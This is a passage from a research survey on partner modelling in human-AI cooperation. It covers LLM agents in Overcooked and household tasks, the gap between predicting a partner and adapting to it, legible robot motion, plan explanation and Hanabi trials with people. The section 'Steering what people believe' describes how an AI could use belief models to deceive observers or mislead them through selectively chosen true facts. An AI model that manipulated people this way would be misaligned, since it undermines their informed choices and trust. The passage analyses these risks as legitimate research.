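v ← v + 0.3 × (outcome − v)

The outcome is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. A hypothesis whose score starts at 0 reaches 0.76 after four correct predictions in a row. Once a score passes 0.7, the system stops generating new hypotheses and relies on the best one. A single wrong prediction would lower the score from 0.76 to 0.23, and the system would start looking for alternatives again.

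These scores rise and fall with the evidence, as a posterior does, but they aren't probabilities. Two incompatible hypotheses can both score 0.9, and a correct prediction raises a hypothesis's score as much when almost any partner would have acted that way as when the action was surprising.

### Predicting a partner without adapting

Both designs assume that a language model with a good idea of what its partner is doing will choose a suitable action. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested this assumption. They introduced the distinction between literal and functional theory of mind. To measure literal theory of mind, or prediction, they counted the share of the partner's moves that a model predicted correctly. To measure functional theory of mind, or adaptation, they used regret, the difference between the points the best possible player would have earned with this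 partner, r*, and the points the model earned, r, summed over all rounds t:

regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

In the simplest experiment, a language model played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. The model gained a point for each win and lost a point for each loss. A player who notices that the opponent always plays rock should play paper from then on. A player who picks moves at random breaks even on average, so its regret is one point per round.

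| Player | Opponent's moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama-2 predicted the opponent almost perfectly but played little better than chance. Mixtral showed a similar gap between prediction and play in Battle of the Sexes, a cooperative game in which both players gain by making the same choice but prefer different ones. It predicted 97.3% of its partner's moves, yet its regret was 2.06 points per round, when it would have been 0.22 if Mixtral had acted on its predictions.

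One reason may be that the researchers asked for the prediction and the move in separate prompts, so the model could move without first working out the prediction. But the gap remained when they put the prediction into the prompt. Even when they told a later model, Llama-3 70B, what its opponent was about to play, its regret in rock, paper, scissors was still 0.24. Regret fell to 0.15 when the prompt stressed maximising the reward, and to 0.10 when they also removed the table of points. Part of the problem was therefore difficulty using a long prompt, which has little to do with understanding other minds.

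The distilled DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained to reason before answering, showed the opposite pattern, adapting very well to a fixed opponent but predicting that opponent poorly. But against an opponent that responded to its moves in a tit-for-tat style, its regret rose to 0.91, compared with 0.22 for the simple learning program.

These models are old, and the DeepSeek result suggests that training in reasoning can narrow the gap in easy cases, but the point about testing still holds. Psychologists can test people with questions about what someone else thinks, because people who know the answer normally use it when they act. Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume language models do the same. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this problem the "knowing-doing gap".

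### Deciding when to drop a plan

In the kitchen, this gap can occur halfway through a skill. Suppose the AI cook correctly infers that the human is fetching an onion, and goes to get a plate. The human then turns round and heads for the plates too. The AI cook may notice, but its controller keeps moving it towards the plates because the skill isn't finished.

Goel and colleagues designed BayesBeliefAgent for this situation. A language model still picks the agent's skills, but a separate program tracks the partner by inverse planning, inferring which skill the partner is using rather than which goal they have.

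The program sets the prior by counting the skills that the partner seems to have completed earlier in the game and adding one to each count so that no skill starts at zero. If there were only two skills and the partner had fetched five onions and one plate, "onion" would start at 6/8, or 0.75. The program then estimates how likely an action is under each skill from what its own controller would do. This assumes that the partner carries out a skill much as the controller would, so the estimate could be wrong for a person who always takes the long way round the counter.

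BayesBeliefAgent interrupts its current skill only if all of these conditions hold:

- The partner's recent actions, up to ten of them, have a combined probability below 0.04 under the skill that the program thought most likely.
- That skill has been the most likely one for at least three updates.
- Its posterior probability was at least 0.65.
- The agent is in the middle of a skill of its own.
- A cooldown of six steps since the last interruption has ended.

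The program runs this test before it updates the posterior with the latest action. Otherwise, the posterior might already have moved to a skill that explains the action, and the contradiction would disappear.

In the earlier kitchen example, a cook who wants an onion steps left with probability 0.88 and right with probability 0.12. After two left steps, the posterior for "onion" is 0.98. If the human then steps right, the posterior falls to 0.88. The three steps have a combined probability of 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.09, so the AI cook carries on. A second right step lowers the combined probability to 0.011. "Onion" has led for three updates and still had a probability of 0.88 before this step, so the AI cook stops and consults the language model.

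By then, the posterior is back to 0.5 for each item. The old estimate has failed, and the AI cook has no information about what should replace it. For such cases, the prompt includes an instruction to act on what the kitchen needs instead of waiting.

The test has a weakness. It multiplies probabilities, so the result gets smaller with every step. Ten steps, each with a probability of 0.7, have a combined probability of 0.028, which counts as a contradiction even though the partner has done nothing odd. The threshold therefore has to suit how predictable the partner's movements normally are.

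### What the interruptions achieved

Goel and colleagues tested BayesBeliefAgent with 12 simulated partners that they had trained to have different preferences. Four varied in their preference for plating food and washing plates, four in their preference for chopping and cooking rice, and four in their preference for fetching mushrooms and rice. The games lasted 2,400 steps and took place in three layouts called Open, Ring and Forced Coordination.

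The main measure is the belief-action gap, the share of decisions at which an agent reads its partner correctly but does not act accordingly. In the Open layout, BayesBeliefAgent identified the partner's skill in 79% of cases and ProAgent in 78%, but their belief-action gaps were 0.20 and 0.41, respectively. BayesBeliefAgent also duplicated its partner's skill 15% of the time, compared with 30% for ProAgent.

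The 0.41 may not belong to ProAgent. A more detailed table in the paper's appendix labels the comparison "ProAgent", but its caption describes BayesBeliefAgent with interruptions switched off. The differences in that table also exactly match those the paper reports elsewhere for the switched-off version. If the caption is right, the equal accuracy is unsurprising, because both versions use the same posterior, and the comparison is a cleaner test of interruption, because nothing else differs.

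The measure also depends on a fixed table of which jobs complement each other. For example, if the partner is preparing meat, preparing rice counts as complementary but preparing more meat never does, even when two orders need meat.

Goel and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The table gives average points per game with GPT-4o as the language model:

| Layout and partners | Full system | Interruptions only | Posterior in prompt only | Neither |
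|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, plating and washing | 1,533 | 1,405 | 1,190 | 1,080 |
| Open, chopping and cooking | 337 | 305 | 263 | 274 |
| Open, fetching | 1,420 | 1,325 | 1,110 | 1,015 |
| Ring, plating and washing | 663 | 610 | 566 | 212 |
| Ring, chopping and cooking | 231 | 225 | 264 | 215 |
| Ring, fetching | 506 | 475 | 439 | 607 |

Using the posterior to decide when to stop usually helped more than describing it to the language model. But scores varied widely between games. In the last row, the version with no partner model scored highest, averaging 607 with a standard deviation of 582. The full system's score advantage over the version without interruptions was statistically clear only in the first and third rows. The evidence for a smaller belief-action gap is stronger, with a clear difference in five of seven comparisons.

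Simpler rules for interrupting earned similar scores but used the language model far more. With the plating and washing partners in the Open layout, BayesBeliefAgent replanned twice per game. There were 43 replans with a rule of replanning every ten steps, 119 when a second language model decided when to replan, and 169 when the agent replanned whenever the partner finished a skill or picked up something relevant. Those rules scored between 1,480 and 1,510 points, close to BayesBeliefAgent's 1,533, so the contradiction test mainly saves computation. With the chopping and cooking partners in the same layout, however, replanning every ten steps scored 515, well above BayesBeliefAgent's 337.

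With the plating and washing partners, the belief-action gap fell from 0.43 to 0.17, a drop that is hard to explain by two interruptions. The default time limit for a skill is 30 steps, so a game should involve at least 80 choices of skill, and two interruptions directly change only two of them. A well-timed switch may improve many later choices, but confirming this would require following individual games.

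With GPT-4o, BayesBeliefAgent scored higher than ProAgent in eight of the nine combinations of layout and partner group. Part of that lead does not come from modelling the partner. In the Open layout with the plating and washing partners, BayesBeliefAgent scored 1,080 even without the posterior or interruptions, while ProAgent scored 732. Hypothetical Minds, despite its stored hypotheses, scored below ProAgent with all three partner groups in Open and only slightly above it in Ring.

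Agents trained by reinforcement learning with varied partners did better in most settings. At least one of two such agents, TALENTS and GAMMA, outscored BayesBeliefAgent with GPT-4o in seven of the nine combinations. With the fetching partners in Ring, TALENTS earned 1,237 points and BayesBeliefAgent earned 506. All the language-model agents scored close to zero in Forced Coordination, where neither player can finish a dish alone.

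A newer language model didn't solve these problems. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 narrowed the belief-action gap in three of six settings and widened it in the other three. ProAgent's scores in Open rose slightly with two partner groups and fell with the third. Both models predate the strongest ones of late 2026. Goel and colleagues also say the system still needs testing with human partners who change strategy during a game.

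### Asking a model to predict its partner

BayesBeliefAgent estimates what the partner is doing now. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, tested whether it also helps to ask the language model what the partner will do next. They used 1,000 household tasks in simulated homes, such as moving plates from a dining table to the kitchen. One copy of a language model controlled a robot, and another copy controlled a simulated human, who could also clean, fill or switch on objects. Both knew the layout of the house but had to find the objects, and they couldn't send each other messages.

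The researchers switched three features on and off in every combination:

- **Partner's state:** when the two were in the same room, each received a short description of what the other was visibly doing, such as picking up an apple. Each also learned what the other could currently see.
- **Object knowledge:** when they were in the same room, each received the position and state of every object that either knew about.
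- **Prediction:** before choosing an action, each had to name its partner's next action.

The table shows what happened to wasted effort (unnecessary rearrangements as a share of all actions) when the researchers added the partner's state alone. It also shows what prediction did to the share of tasks completed, both with no shared information and with both kinds:

| Language model | Wasted effort, adding partner's state | Success, adding prediction, nothing shared | Success, adding prediction, both kinds shared |
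|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.3% → 58.5% | 60.9% → 55.0% | 62.3% → 57.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B (compressed) | 39.4% → 36.5% | 76.0% → 72.9% | 77.5% → 72.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 44.3% → 33.0% | 80.4% → 76.0% | 81.1% → 78.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% → 28.1% | 82.3% → 75.2% | 82.4% → 80.0% |

Seeing the partner's state reduced wasted effort for all four models. Sharing object knowledge alone shortened the tasks by about a quarter for Gemini and DeepSeek, with almost no change in their success rates. It lowered the smallest model's success rate from 60.9% to 54.3%. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that this model couldn't work out who had moved the objects, because the shared information didn't include that. When the model could also see what its partner was doing, its success rate rose to 62.3%.

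Asking for a prediction lowered success in 15 of 16 comparisons (four models, each with four combinations of shared information), by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points. In the remaining comparison, the smallest model's success rose by 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error. The researchers ran each condition only once, but chance is unlikely to explain 15 changes in the same direction.

The researchers suggest that the agents committed too early. If the AI cook predicts that the human will bring the plate, it leaves the plate alone, and if the prediction is wrong, nobody brings it. Consistent with this, wasted effort fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons when the researchers asked for predictions. The agents got in each other's way less but left more jobs undone.

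The predictions were also poor. With nothing shared, the DeepSeek robot named the right type of action 28% of the time, even though the scoring also accepted the action its partner was already carrying out. With both kinds of information, this rose to 49%, and predicting lowered success by 2.4 points instead of 7.1. The pattern was weaker for Gemini and absent for the Llama models. When the researchers accepted only the partner's next action, no model got the type right much more than a third of the time. Even with complete knowledge of the house, the Llama models reached at most 46% accuracy.

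The form of the prediction may have added to the damage. The decision rule in the kitchen example weighs each possibility by its probability, so an AI cook that is unsure can keep watching. A language model that has to name one action doesn't record how unsure it is. If it then treats a 40% guess as a fact, the guess is less useful to it than the human's current position would be.

The extra work of making a prediction may also have caused part of the drop. The prediction prompts were longer because they described the partner's possible actions, and the model had to fit its reasoning, its prediction and its own action into a reply of at most 250 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers could have tested this by asking the model for an equally long answer to an unrelated question.

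DeepSeek V3.2 completed the most tasks of the four models but had the largest drop when nothing was shared. A more capable model might still predict its partner well enough to benefit, and none of these four was a frontier model in late 2026.

The result is compatible with the success of BayesBeliefAgent because the two systems use their partner models differently. BayesBeliefAgent recognises a skill already under way, keeps a probability for each alternative, and acts on a change only when the evidence is strong. The prompts in the household experiment required a new guess about the future at every decision.

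### Talking about the partner

A model that mentions its partner often isn't necessarily a better teammate. In the household study, when models weren't instructed to predict, those that completed more tasks also mentioned their partners more often. The robot mentioned its partner in 10% of its decisions with the smallest model and 39% with DeepSeek. Instructions to predict raised this to between 55% and 100%, but success fell.

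Shaji, Hassan and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in a game where two agents collect coloured objects and match the colours of boxes (*Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior*). The agents could talk, and each started with a tool that the other lacked. Language models then searched the transcripts for signs of partner modelling, such as taking the partner's perspective or planning around their actions.

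MiniMax-M2 showed far fewer of these signs than the other two models. It often tried to do the whole task alone and repeated work its partner had already done. It still succeeded in 96.3% of sessions, compared with 97.9% for GLM-4.6 and 50% for Qwen3-Coder, and took about as long as GLM-4.6. In this game, a capable agent could apparently succeed with little visible attention to its partner. However, the agent could have modeled its partner without this showing in the transcripts, and success within 30 minutes is a lenient standard for teamwork.

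### From answering questions to acting

Fei and Zhao (2026) report a more favourable result for explicit mental variables in *Mental World Modeling*. They argue that a system that predicts how a scene will develop should represent what the people in it believe, want, feel and consider acceptable, as well as where the objects are. In one example, someone moves a woman's mug to a cabinet while she is looking away. A system that tracks only the objects wrongly predicts what she will do, for the same reason that the AI cook misjudged the human who hadn't seen the third onion go in.

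Their system, MENTIS, uses a language model without further training to choose what a character in a story, a set of pictures or a video would do next. It picks from six options as follows:

1. It lists the physical facts of the scene and the mental states of the people in it.
2. It works out what the character can see, hear and know.
3. It divides each option into a physical action and its meaning. Laying a newspaper over a folder, for instance, may be an attempt to hide it.
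4. It predicts how each option would change the scene and everyone's mental states.
5. It scores the results for consistency with the character's mind, physical plausibility and social appropriateness, and a fixed rule selects the best.

Fei and Zhao tested the approach with eight language models. With every model, the full version performed best and removing the mental variables hurt performance. The variables helped most in scenes about relations between people. By replacing the output of individual steps with correct answers, they traced most of the remaining gap between the system and people to step 4. That is a concern for cooperation because an assistant has to predict how its own action will change what the person believes and does.

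The experiment measures something close to literal theory of mind. MENTIS chooses from a list that already contains a suitable action, and no partner moves while it considers six possible futures. It also never has to deal with the consequences of its choice. *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a more detailed model of how a person's past experience and biases shape their mental state, but it also aims to predict behaviour rather than to act with anyone.

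The studies of acting give little reason to expect the gains to carry over automatically. Llama-2 predicted its opponent's behavior but did not act on the prediction, while the household agents followed their predictions and completed fewer tasks. Even accurate information about what a person is thinking may add little to what the model can already observe. The ALMANAC annotations, for example, improved GPT-5.5's predictions of a follower's next action by only two percentage points.

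Fei and Zhao expect mental variables to be worth the extra computation only when the person is unaware of something that matters, the person's mental state changes which action is best, and the action carries a social meaning beyond its physical effect. If any of these conditions is missing, they say, a simpler model may be enough. In Overcooked-AI, both players see the whole kitchen and fetching an onion has little social meaning, so results from the game may understate the value of mental variables. A household robot that silently moves a misplaced medicine bottle is a better test, because the owner may not know that the bottle was moved or why.

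A direct test would have a language model work on such tasks with a partner who keeps moving while it thinks. Two versions of the agent would use the same language model, see the partner's actions, and have the same time for each decision, but one would also infer the partner's beliefs and goals. If that version answered questions about the partner better but completed no more tasks, the researchers would know that the problem lay in using the inferences rather than in making them.

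## Modelling what the human believes about the AI

Suppose the two cooks meet head-on in a passage two squares wide. The AI cook predicts that the human will keep walking, so it moves to the free side. But the human expects the AI cook to keep walking and moves over too, so they block each other again. The AI cook's prediction is wrong because its first-order model leaves out the human's reaction to the AI. To predict that reaction, the AI cook needs a second-order model, which includes what the human expects it to do.

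Ignoring the human's reaction can also make the AI do unnecessary work. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a human and an AI who need both a hydrant and a fire extinguisher to put out a fire. The hydrant is closer to the human. If the AI assumes that the human will take the hydrant whatever the AI does, it makes the long trip to the extinguisher. But if the human is watching, the AI can head for the hydrant, and the human will see this and get the extinguisher.

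Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, want an AI partner to have at least two models. One covers the person's task and goals, so that the AI can anticipate what the person needs. The other covers what the person thinks the AI's task and goals are, so that the AI can act in ways the person understands or explain itself when it can't.

### Predictable and legible motion

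*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defined measures for two inferences people make when they watch a robot move. Predictable motion is what an observer who knows the goal expects, so P(path | goal) is high. Legible motion lets an observer infer the goal early, so P(goal | path so far) is high.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, calculate both from a cost C, which stands for how inefficient a path looks to the observer. C could simply be the path's length. The predictability score is

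predictability(path) = exp(−C(path))

For legibility, the observer does inverse planning with the robot as the subject. The probability of a goal G depends on how much the path so far adds to the best possible route to G:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−[C(path so far) + V(here, G) − V(start, G)])

V is the cost of the best route from a given point to G. The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal over the movement, with more weight on the early part.

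For example, a robot hand might reach for the right-hand bottle of two. Both bottles are 40 cm ahead, one 10 cm to the left of the hand and the other 10 cm to the right, and each 10 cm of movement carries a one-point penalty. The most predictable path is a straight line to the right-hand bottle. Halfway along it, the hand is about 21 cm from that bottle and 25 cm from the other, so the observer gives the true goal a probability of only 0.61. If the hand instead swings out to the right, so that it is 15 cm to the right of its starting point when it is 20 cm forward, it is still about 21 cm from the true goal but 32 cm from the other bottle, and the probability rises to 0.76. However, this path is 46 cm long instead of 41, and its predictability score is about a third lower.

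Dragan and colleagues tested this with videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm, each reaching for one of two objects. Dragan and Srinivasa report results from 432 people. Some stopped the video when they thought they knew the goal, then named it. Legible paths averaged 6.75 on a score that rewards early correct answers, and predictable paths averaged 5.73. Random guessing would score 2.5. Other participants imagined the path they expected, then rated how well the video matched it. Predictable paths scored 0.8 points higher on this seven-point scale. Both differences were statistically significant but small, and the type of path explained about 2% of the variation in scores.

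The predictability result held clearly only for the dot. The paper also counts the human arm as support, but it gives a p-value of 0.28, which is not significant unless it is a misprint. For HERB, people found the legible path at least as predictable as the straight one. The researchers then asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, and got five different answers. One expected it to move one joint at a time, and another thought its hand was so big that it would have to avoid knocking over the other object. To be predictable, a robot therefore has to account for what a particular person believes about its body, and no single cost C will suit everyone.

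The formula also puts no limit on exaggeration. With two objects, the legibility score keeps improving as the path bends further away from the wrong one, but real observers eventually decide that the robot is broken or doing something else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore search for the most legible path under a cap on its cost. They tried seven caps with 297 people, and legibility rose up to a cap of 40 and then levelled off. In a follow-up with 90 people who saw only the first half of the movement, those who watched a path with a cap of 320 were more likely to believe the robot was going for neither object than those who watched one with a cap of 40.

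In these studies people watched videos, but *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) also tested such motion in a physical task that people did with a robot. The results suggest that the motion improved performance and made people more comfortable with the robot.

### Following the expected plan or explaining a better one

A robot's whole plan can also puzzle people, even if each movement is clear. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University studies this problem by giving the AI both a model of its own task and an estimate of the human's model of that task. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives, or it may fall over. Tucking in the arm looks like a wasted action to someone who doesn't know this.

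The robot can choose an explicable plan, one that works in reality and is close to the best plan in the human's model. Such a plan may be inefficient or, as with the Fetch robot, may not exist. The robot can instead keep its own plan and correct the human's model, which the researchers call model reconciliation. They look for the smallest set of corrections that makes the robot's plan the best one in the human's model too. The Fetch robot only has to explain that it can move only when its arm is tucked. The person also doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the robot's body, but the plan makes sense without that fact.

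Suppose the AI cook needs a clean plate. The near rack is three steps away, but its plates are dirty and washing one takes five steps. The far rack is six steps away and its plates are clean, so the AI cook sets off for the far rack. The human thinks that the near plates are clean, that washing takes one step, and that soup cooks for ten steps instead of 20. The table shows what each plan would cost in the human's model after different corrections:

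| What the AI cook tells the human | Near rack | Far rack | Does the far rack look best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 6 | No |
| The near plates are dirty | 4 | 6 | No |
| Washing takes five steps | 3 | 6 | No |
| Both of these facts | 8 | 6 | Yes |

The smallest explanation that works contains both facts about the plates and leaves out the cooking time, which doesn't affect the choice. Alternatively, the AI cook could do what the human expects and go to the near rack, which would take eight steps instead of six. It should explain if explaining would delay the team by less than two steps, or if the human will need the same facts again later.

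The smallest explanation can stop working when the person learns something else. For instance, they might hear that the way to the far rack is longer than it looks and decide the plan was bad, because they still don't know about another problem at the near rack. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a monotonic explanation, which includes enough facts that no other true correction would make the plan look wrong. This explanation is usually longer, so it takes more effort to follow.

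The method assumes that the AI already has an accurate estimate of the human's model and that the human can plan as well as the AI. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the AI would have to learn this model. Several explanations can also tie for smallest, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that users value some more than others even when they are equivalent in theory.

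### Training with a partner who interprets the AI's moves

Yu and colleagues tested whether accounting for people's beliefs about the AI improves the team's results. In their game, a human and an AI move around an 8 × 8 grid. Each can reach one of two goals, and they earn points only if they finish at matching goals, such as two stars or two triangles. They can see each other but can't communicate, and they lose the chance to score if they collide.

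The researchers built the AI as follows:

1. They recorded 190 people moving towards goals that the researchers had assigned, and trained a network to imitate them. It predicted the next move of people it hadn't seen 79% of the time, compared with 45% for a model that assumed everyone took the shortest path.
2. They built a simulated human who infers the AI's goal from its moves, on the assumption that it walks the way people do and pays no attention to its partner.
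3. They trained the AI by reinforcement learning with this simulated human as its partner.

In step 2, the simulated human does inverse planning, using the imitation network's probabilities for each move under each goal. The AI can learn from this partner that its early moves influence where the partner goes.

Yu and colleagues then assigned 400 people to play 30 games each with one of five AIs. The AI trained with the belief model scored highest. It scored significantly higher than an AI trained with a cloned human who ignores the AI (p < 0.0001). The AI trained with that cloned human did not score significantly differently from one trained by Fictitious Co-Play, which uses varied partners and no human data.

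In the simulations, a second-order belief model helped only when the human was paying attention to the AI. With simulated humans who inferred the AI's goal, the AI trained with the model scored 0.77 and the one trained without it scored 0.66. With simulated humans who ignored the AI, the scores were 0.58 with the model and 0.63 without it.

One layout shows how the benefit arises. The AI trained with the belief model moved up at the start, which signalled that it was heading for the star, and 10 of 12 people also went to the star. An AI trained by self-play moved down without making its goal clear, and only 5 of 13 people reached the matching goal. In another layout, most of the AIs waited until the human had shown a preference, and the belief model made little difference.

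In a separate experiment, 300 people identified an AI agent's goal from part of its path only 55% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They did better when the researchers had trained the agent to make its goal clear, and best when that training used the belief model based on real human behaviour. Much of the benefit in the game may therefore come from the AI making its goal easier to recognise, and less from correctly predicting what people would conclude from ordinary moves.

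The result is good evidence that an AI should expect its partner to react to it, but it is less clear that the AI needs this particular model of the partner's beliefs. The AI used for comparison had trained with a partner who didn't react at all, so it would be useful to test against an AI trained with a partner who follows a simple rule, such as heading for whichever goal matches the one nearest the AI. The game also has only two outcomes to coordinate on, and Yu and colleagues assume that how people interpret the AI doesn't change over time.

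### How people form their models of an AI partner

A second-order model has to include people's mistakes about the AI. Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021), in *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, studied these mistakes in a word game. An AI called WordBot gave one-word hints, and the player tried to guess the target word. Eleven people played while thinking aloud. Another 89 played online and then answered questions about how WordBot worked. The researchers compared the more successful half of the online players with the rest, and three of the seven answers differed significantly. Higher numbers mean a stronger belief:

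| Belief about WordBot | Frequent winners | Others | How WordBot actually played |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adjusts its hints to wrong guesses | 3.9 | 4.6 | It rarely did |
| It remembers earlier rounds | 3.6 | 4.4 | It didn't |
| It gives many hints that are opposites | 3.5 | 4.6 | 11% of its hints were opposites |

The less successful players overestimated WordBot. Someone who thinks the hints respond to their guesses will look for meaning in meaningless changes of hint. In the think-aloud sessions, some players made up justifications for bad hints or thought themselves stupid for not understanding them.

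The study doesn't show whether a better mental model helped people win. Winning might also have taught them more about WordBot, or some people might be better at both. Practice alone didn't seem to help, because the models of people who played ten rounds were no more accurate than those of people who played five. A technical description wouldn't have been enough either. WordBot had access to a database of facts about Paris, including that it is the capital of France, but its hints for "Paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant".

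*Bridging the Gap*, by Ashktorab, Bouneffouf and colleagues, summarises a 2019 experiment in which Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that people form accurate mental models of an AI more easily when it is simple and doesn't behave randomly. Knowing when an AI tends to fail lets people decide when to check its work.

An update can make this knowledge outdated. Suppose an AI handles 100 orders and gets 20 wrong, all of them fish soups. The human knows this and corrects every one, so the team makes no mistakes. An update then reduces the errors to ten, all of them onion soups, which the human has learned not to check. The AI is more accurate, but the team now serves ten wrong soups. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues showed that updates can harm teams in this way. They proposed training the new version with an extra penalty for errors that the old version didn't make.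 The alternative is to tell people what has changed, which is model reconciliation applied to the AI's weaknesses.

### Where to stop the regress

Economists who study games use levels of reasoning to describe how players' models of each other can nest without limit. A level-0 player ignores the other player, a level-1 player responds to a level-0 partner, a level-2 player responds to a level-1 partner, and so on.

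In the narrow passage, a level-0 cook keeps walking. A level-1 cook expects this and moves over. A level-2 cook expects the partner to move over, so keeps walking, and a level-3 cook moves over. Two cooks at the same level make the same choice and block each other, however high that level is. The AI cook gets past if it reasons one or three levels above the human, but not two, so deeper reasoning helps only if the AI cook knows the human's level. It may be easier to move over early and visibly, so that the human can respond, or to rely on a convention such as always passing on the right.

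Modellers usually stop after one or two levels of recursion. Yu and colleagues' simulated human is at level 1 and assumes that the AI ignores it. They note that their model could go higher but don't extend it. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses an animated world in which a robot models a piece of cheese that models the robot. The cheese assumes that the robot moves at random, which ends the recursion. Ashktorab and colleagues argue that people and AI systems need at least second-order models of each other to get the full benefit of working together, and mention systems that continue the recursion to a fixed depth.

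The assumption at the lowest level affects every level above it. When Yu and colleagues asked 200 people to infer an agent's goal in a simpler grid, a level-1 model based on human-like walking matched 58% of their answers, while one based on optimal walking matched 50%. Improving the lowest level may therefore help more than adding another on top. Other methods don't use levels. Swamy and colleagues assumed that the human already knew the robot's plan, and in models of shared agency both partners reason about what "we" should do.

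### Steering what people believe

An AI that can predict how its actions will change a person's beliefs can also choose actions that create false ones. A legible robot picks the path that maximises the probability an observer assigns to its true goal. A robot can deceive the observer by using a false goal in the same formula. Dragan's thesis extends the mathematics of legible motion to deception.

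Chandra and colleagues demonstrate this in animated stories, where misleading the audience can be part of the storytelling. Their program searches for actions that lead a simulated viewer to particular conclusions. For a plot twist, it maximises the viewer's belief that the robot is helpful in the first half of the story and hostile in the second. In the resulting animation, the robot pushes the cheese onto the tile the cheese is trying to reach, then keeps pushing and traps it against a wall. The same program can also make a character's real motives clearer. In one study, viewers were nine times as likely to recognise the relationship between two characters as when the characters simply pursued their goals efficiently.

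Sreedharan and colleagues discuss lies and deception in their book. They point out that we tend to attribute human qualities to anything that behaves even remotely like a human, which makes people easier to manipulate. They add that people may not notice when an apparently simple tool is modelling them. They question whether AI systems should tell even white lies, and call for systems whose overarching goal is to benefit the people they work with. Designers still have to turn that aim into rules that constrain the system.

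Model reconciliation requires every correction to move the human's model closer to the AI's own, so the AI can't invent a fact to make its plan look good. The AI cook could not falsely claim that the near plates were broken. But it can still mislead by choosing which true facts to mention. Monotonic explanations give better protection, because the person would still accept the plan after learning everything else the AI knows. Neither requirement helps if the AI's own model is wrong. Chakraborti and colleagues also let the human dispute an explanation, which may change the AI's model instead.

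Other proposals give the person more control. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), the person asks why the AI didn't do something else, and the question becomes a constraint on a new plan. If the human asked why the AI cook didn't use the near rack, the AI would make a plan that uses it, and the human could compare the results. Ashktorab and colleagues want people to be able to see and correct the AI's model of them, including its estimate of what they believe about it. They also want the AI to be able to see and update the person's model of it. They warn that this could do harm in competitive settings, where a partner could exploit what it learned. In a fast game, people would also have little time to read or correct the AI's model.

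A shared reward reduces the AI's incentive to deceive, since a person with false beliefs usually makes a worse teammate, but the AI can still have an incentive to steer. When Yu and colleagues' AI led 10 of 12 people to the star, both goals were worth the same and nobody lost anything. If some of those people had preferred the triangle for a reason the score didn't include, the AI would have had the same incentive to lead them to the star, and its signal would have been just as honest. To protect people in that situation, the AI would have to be unsure what they want, as in an assistance game, and give them a chance to show their preference before it makes the first move.

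## Trials with human partners

People who find an AI partner confusing or annoying can ignore it, work around it or stop trying. Simulated partners rarely do any of these, so good results with them may not carry over to people.

### Why simulated partners are a weak test

Most simulated partners play the same way in the fiftieth game as in the first. A person learns what to expect from the AI, gets tired, misreads some of its moves, and may stop trusting it after one bad mistake. Designers could program a simulated partner to do all this, but that would test the AI against their own guesses about people.

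Published scores from the card game Hanabi give some idea of the gap. Two players cooperate to build five piles of cards, one per colour, from 1 to 5. They see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use a token to give a hint that identifies all the partner's cards of one colour or number. The team loses if it plays three wrong cards, and a perfect score is 25. Because hints are scarce, players have to work out why their partner chose a particular one.

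Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, collected average scores for programs with different kinds of partner:

| Program | With a copy of itself | With unfamiliar programs | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD+AUX (learned) | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play (learned) | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| Intentional AI (rule-based) | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

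SAD+AUX scored almost as well as Other-Play in games with other programs, but its score fell from 21.1 to 9.2 with people. Intentional AI was far behind both with other programs but nearly matched Other-Play with people. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) says that Intentional AI uses an explicit mental model of the human player and the conventions people follow when they give hints. The same paper puts the average score for pairs of people on one Hanabi website at 17. The studies behind the table used different test conditions, and few people played with Other-Play, so small differences mean little, though SAD+AUX's drop is harder to dismiss.

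What people learn during a trial can also change its result. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed experiments in which an AI advised people. Teams tended to do better in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out, though the evidence was tentative. AI explanations were associated with better results when people also got this feedback and with worse results when they didn't. Researchers can't observe either effect with a simulated partner that never learns.

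### What trials measure

The usual objective measures are the team's score, completion time and number of errors. Some trials also measure the person's share of the work. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, counted the blocks that people placed or broke in Minecraft.

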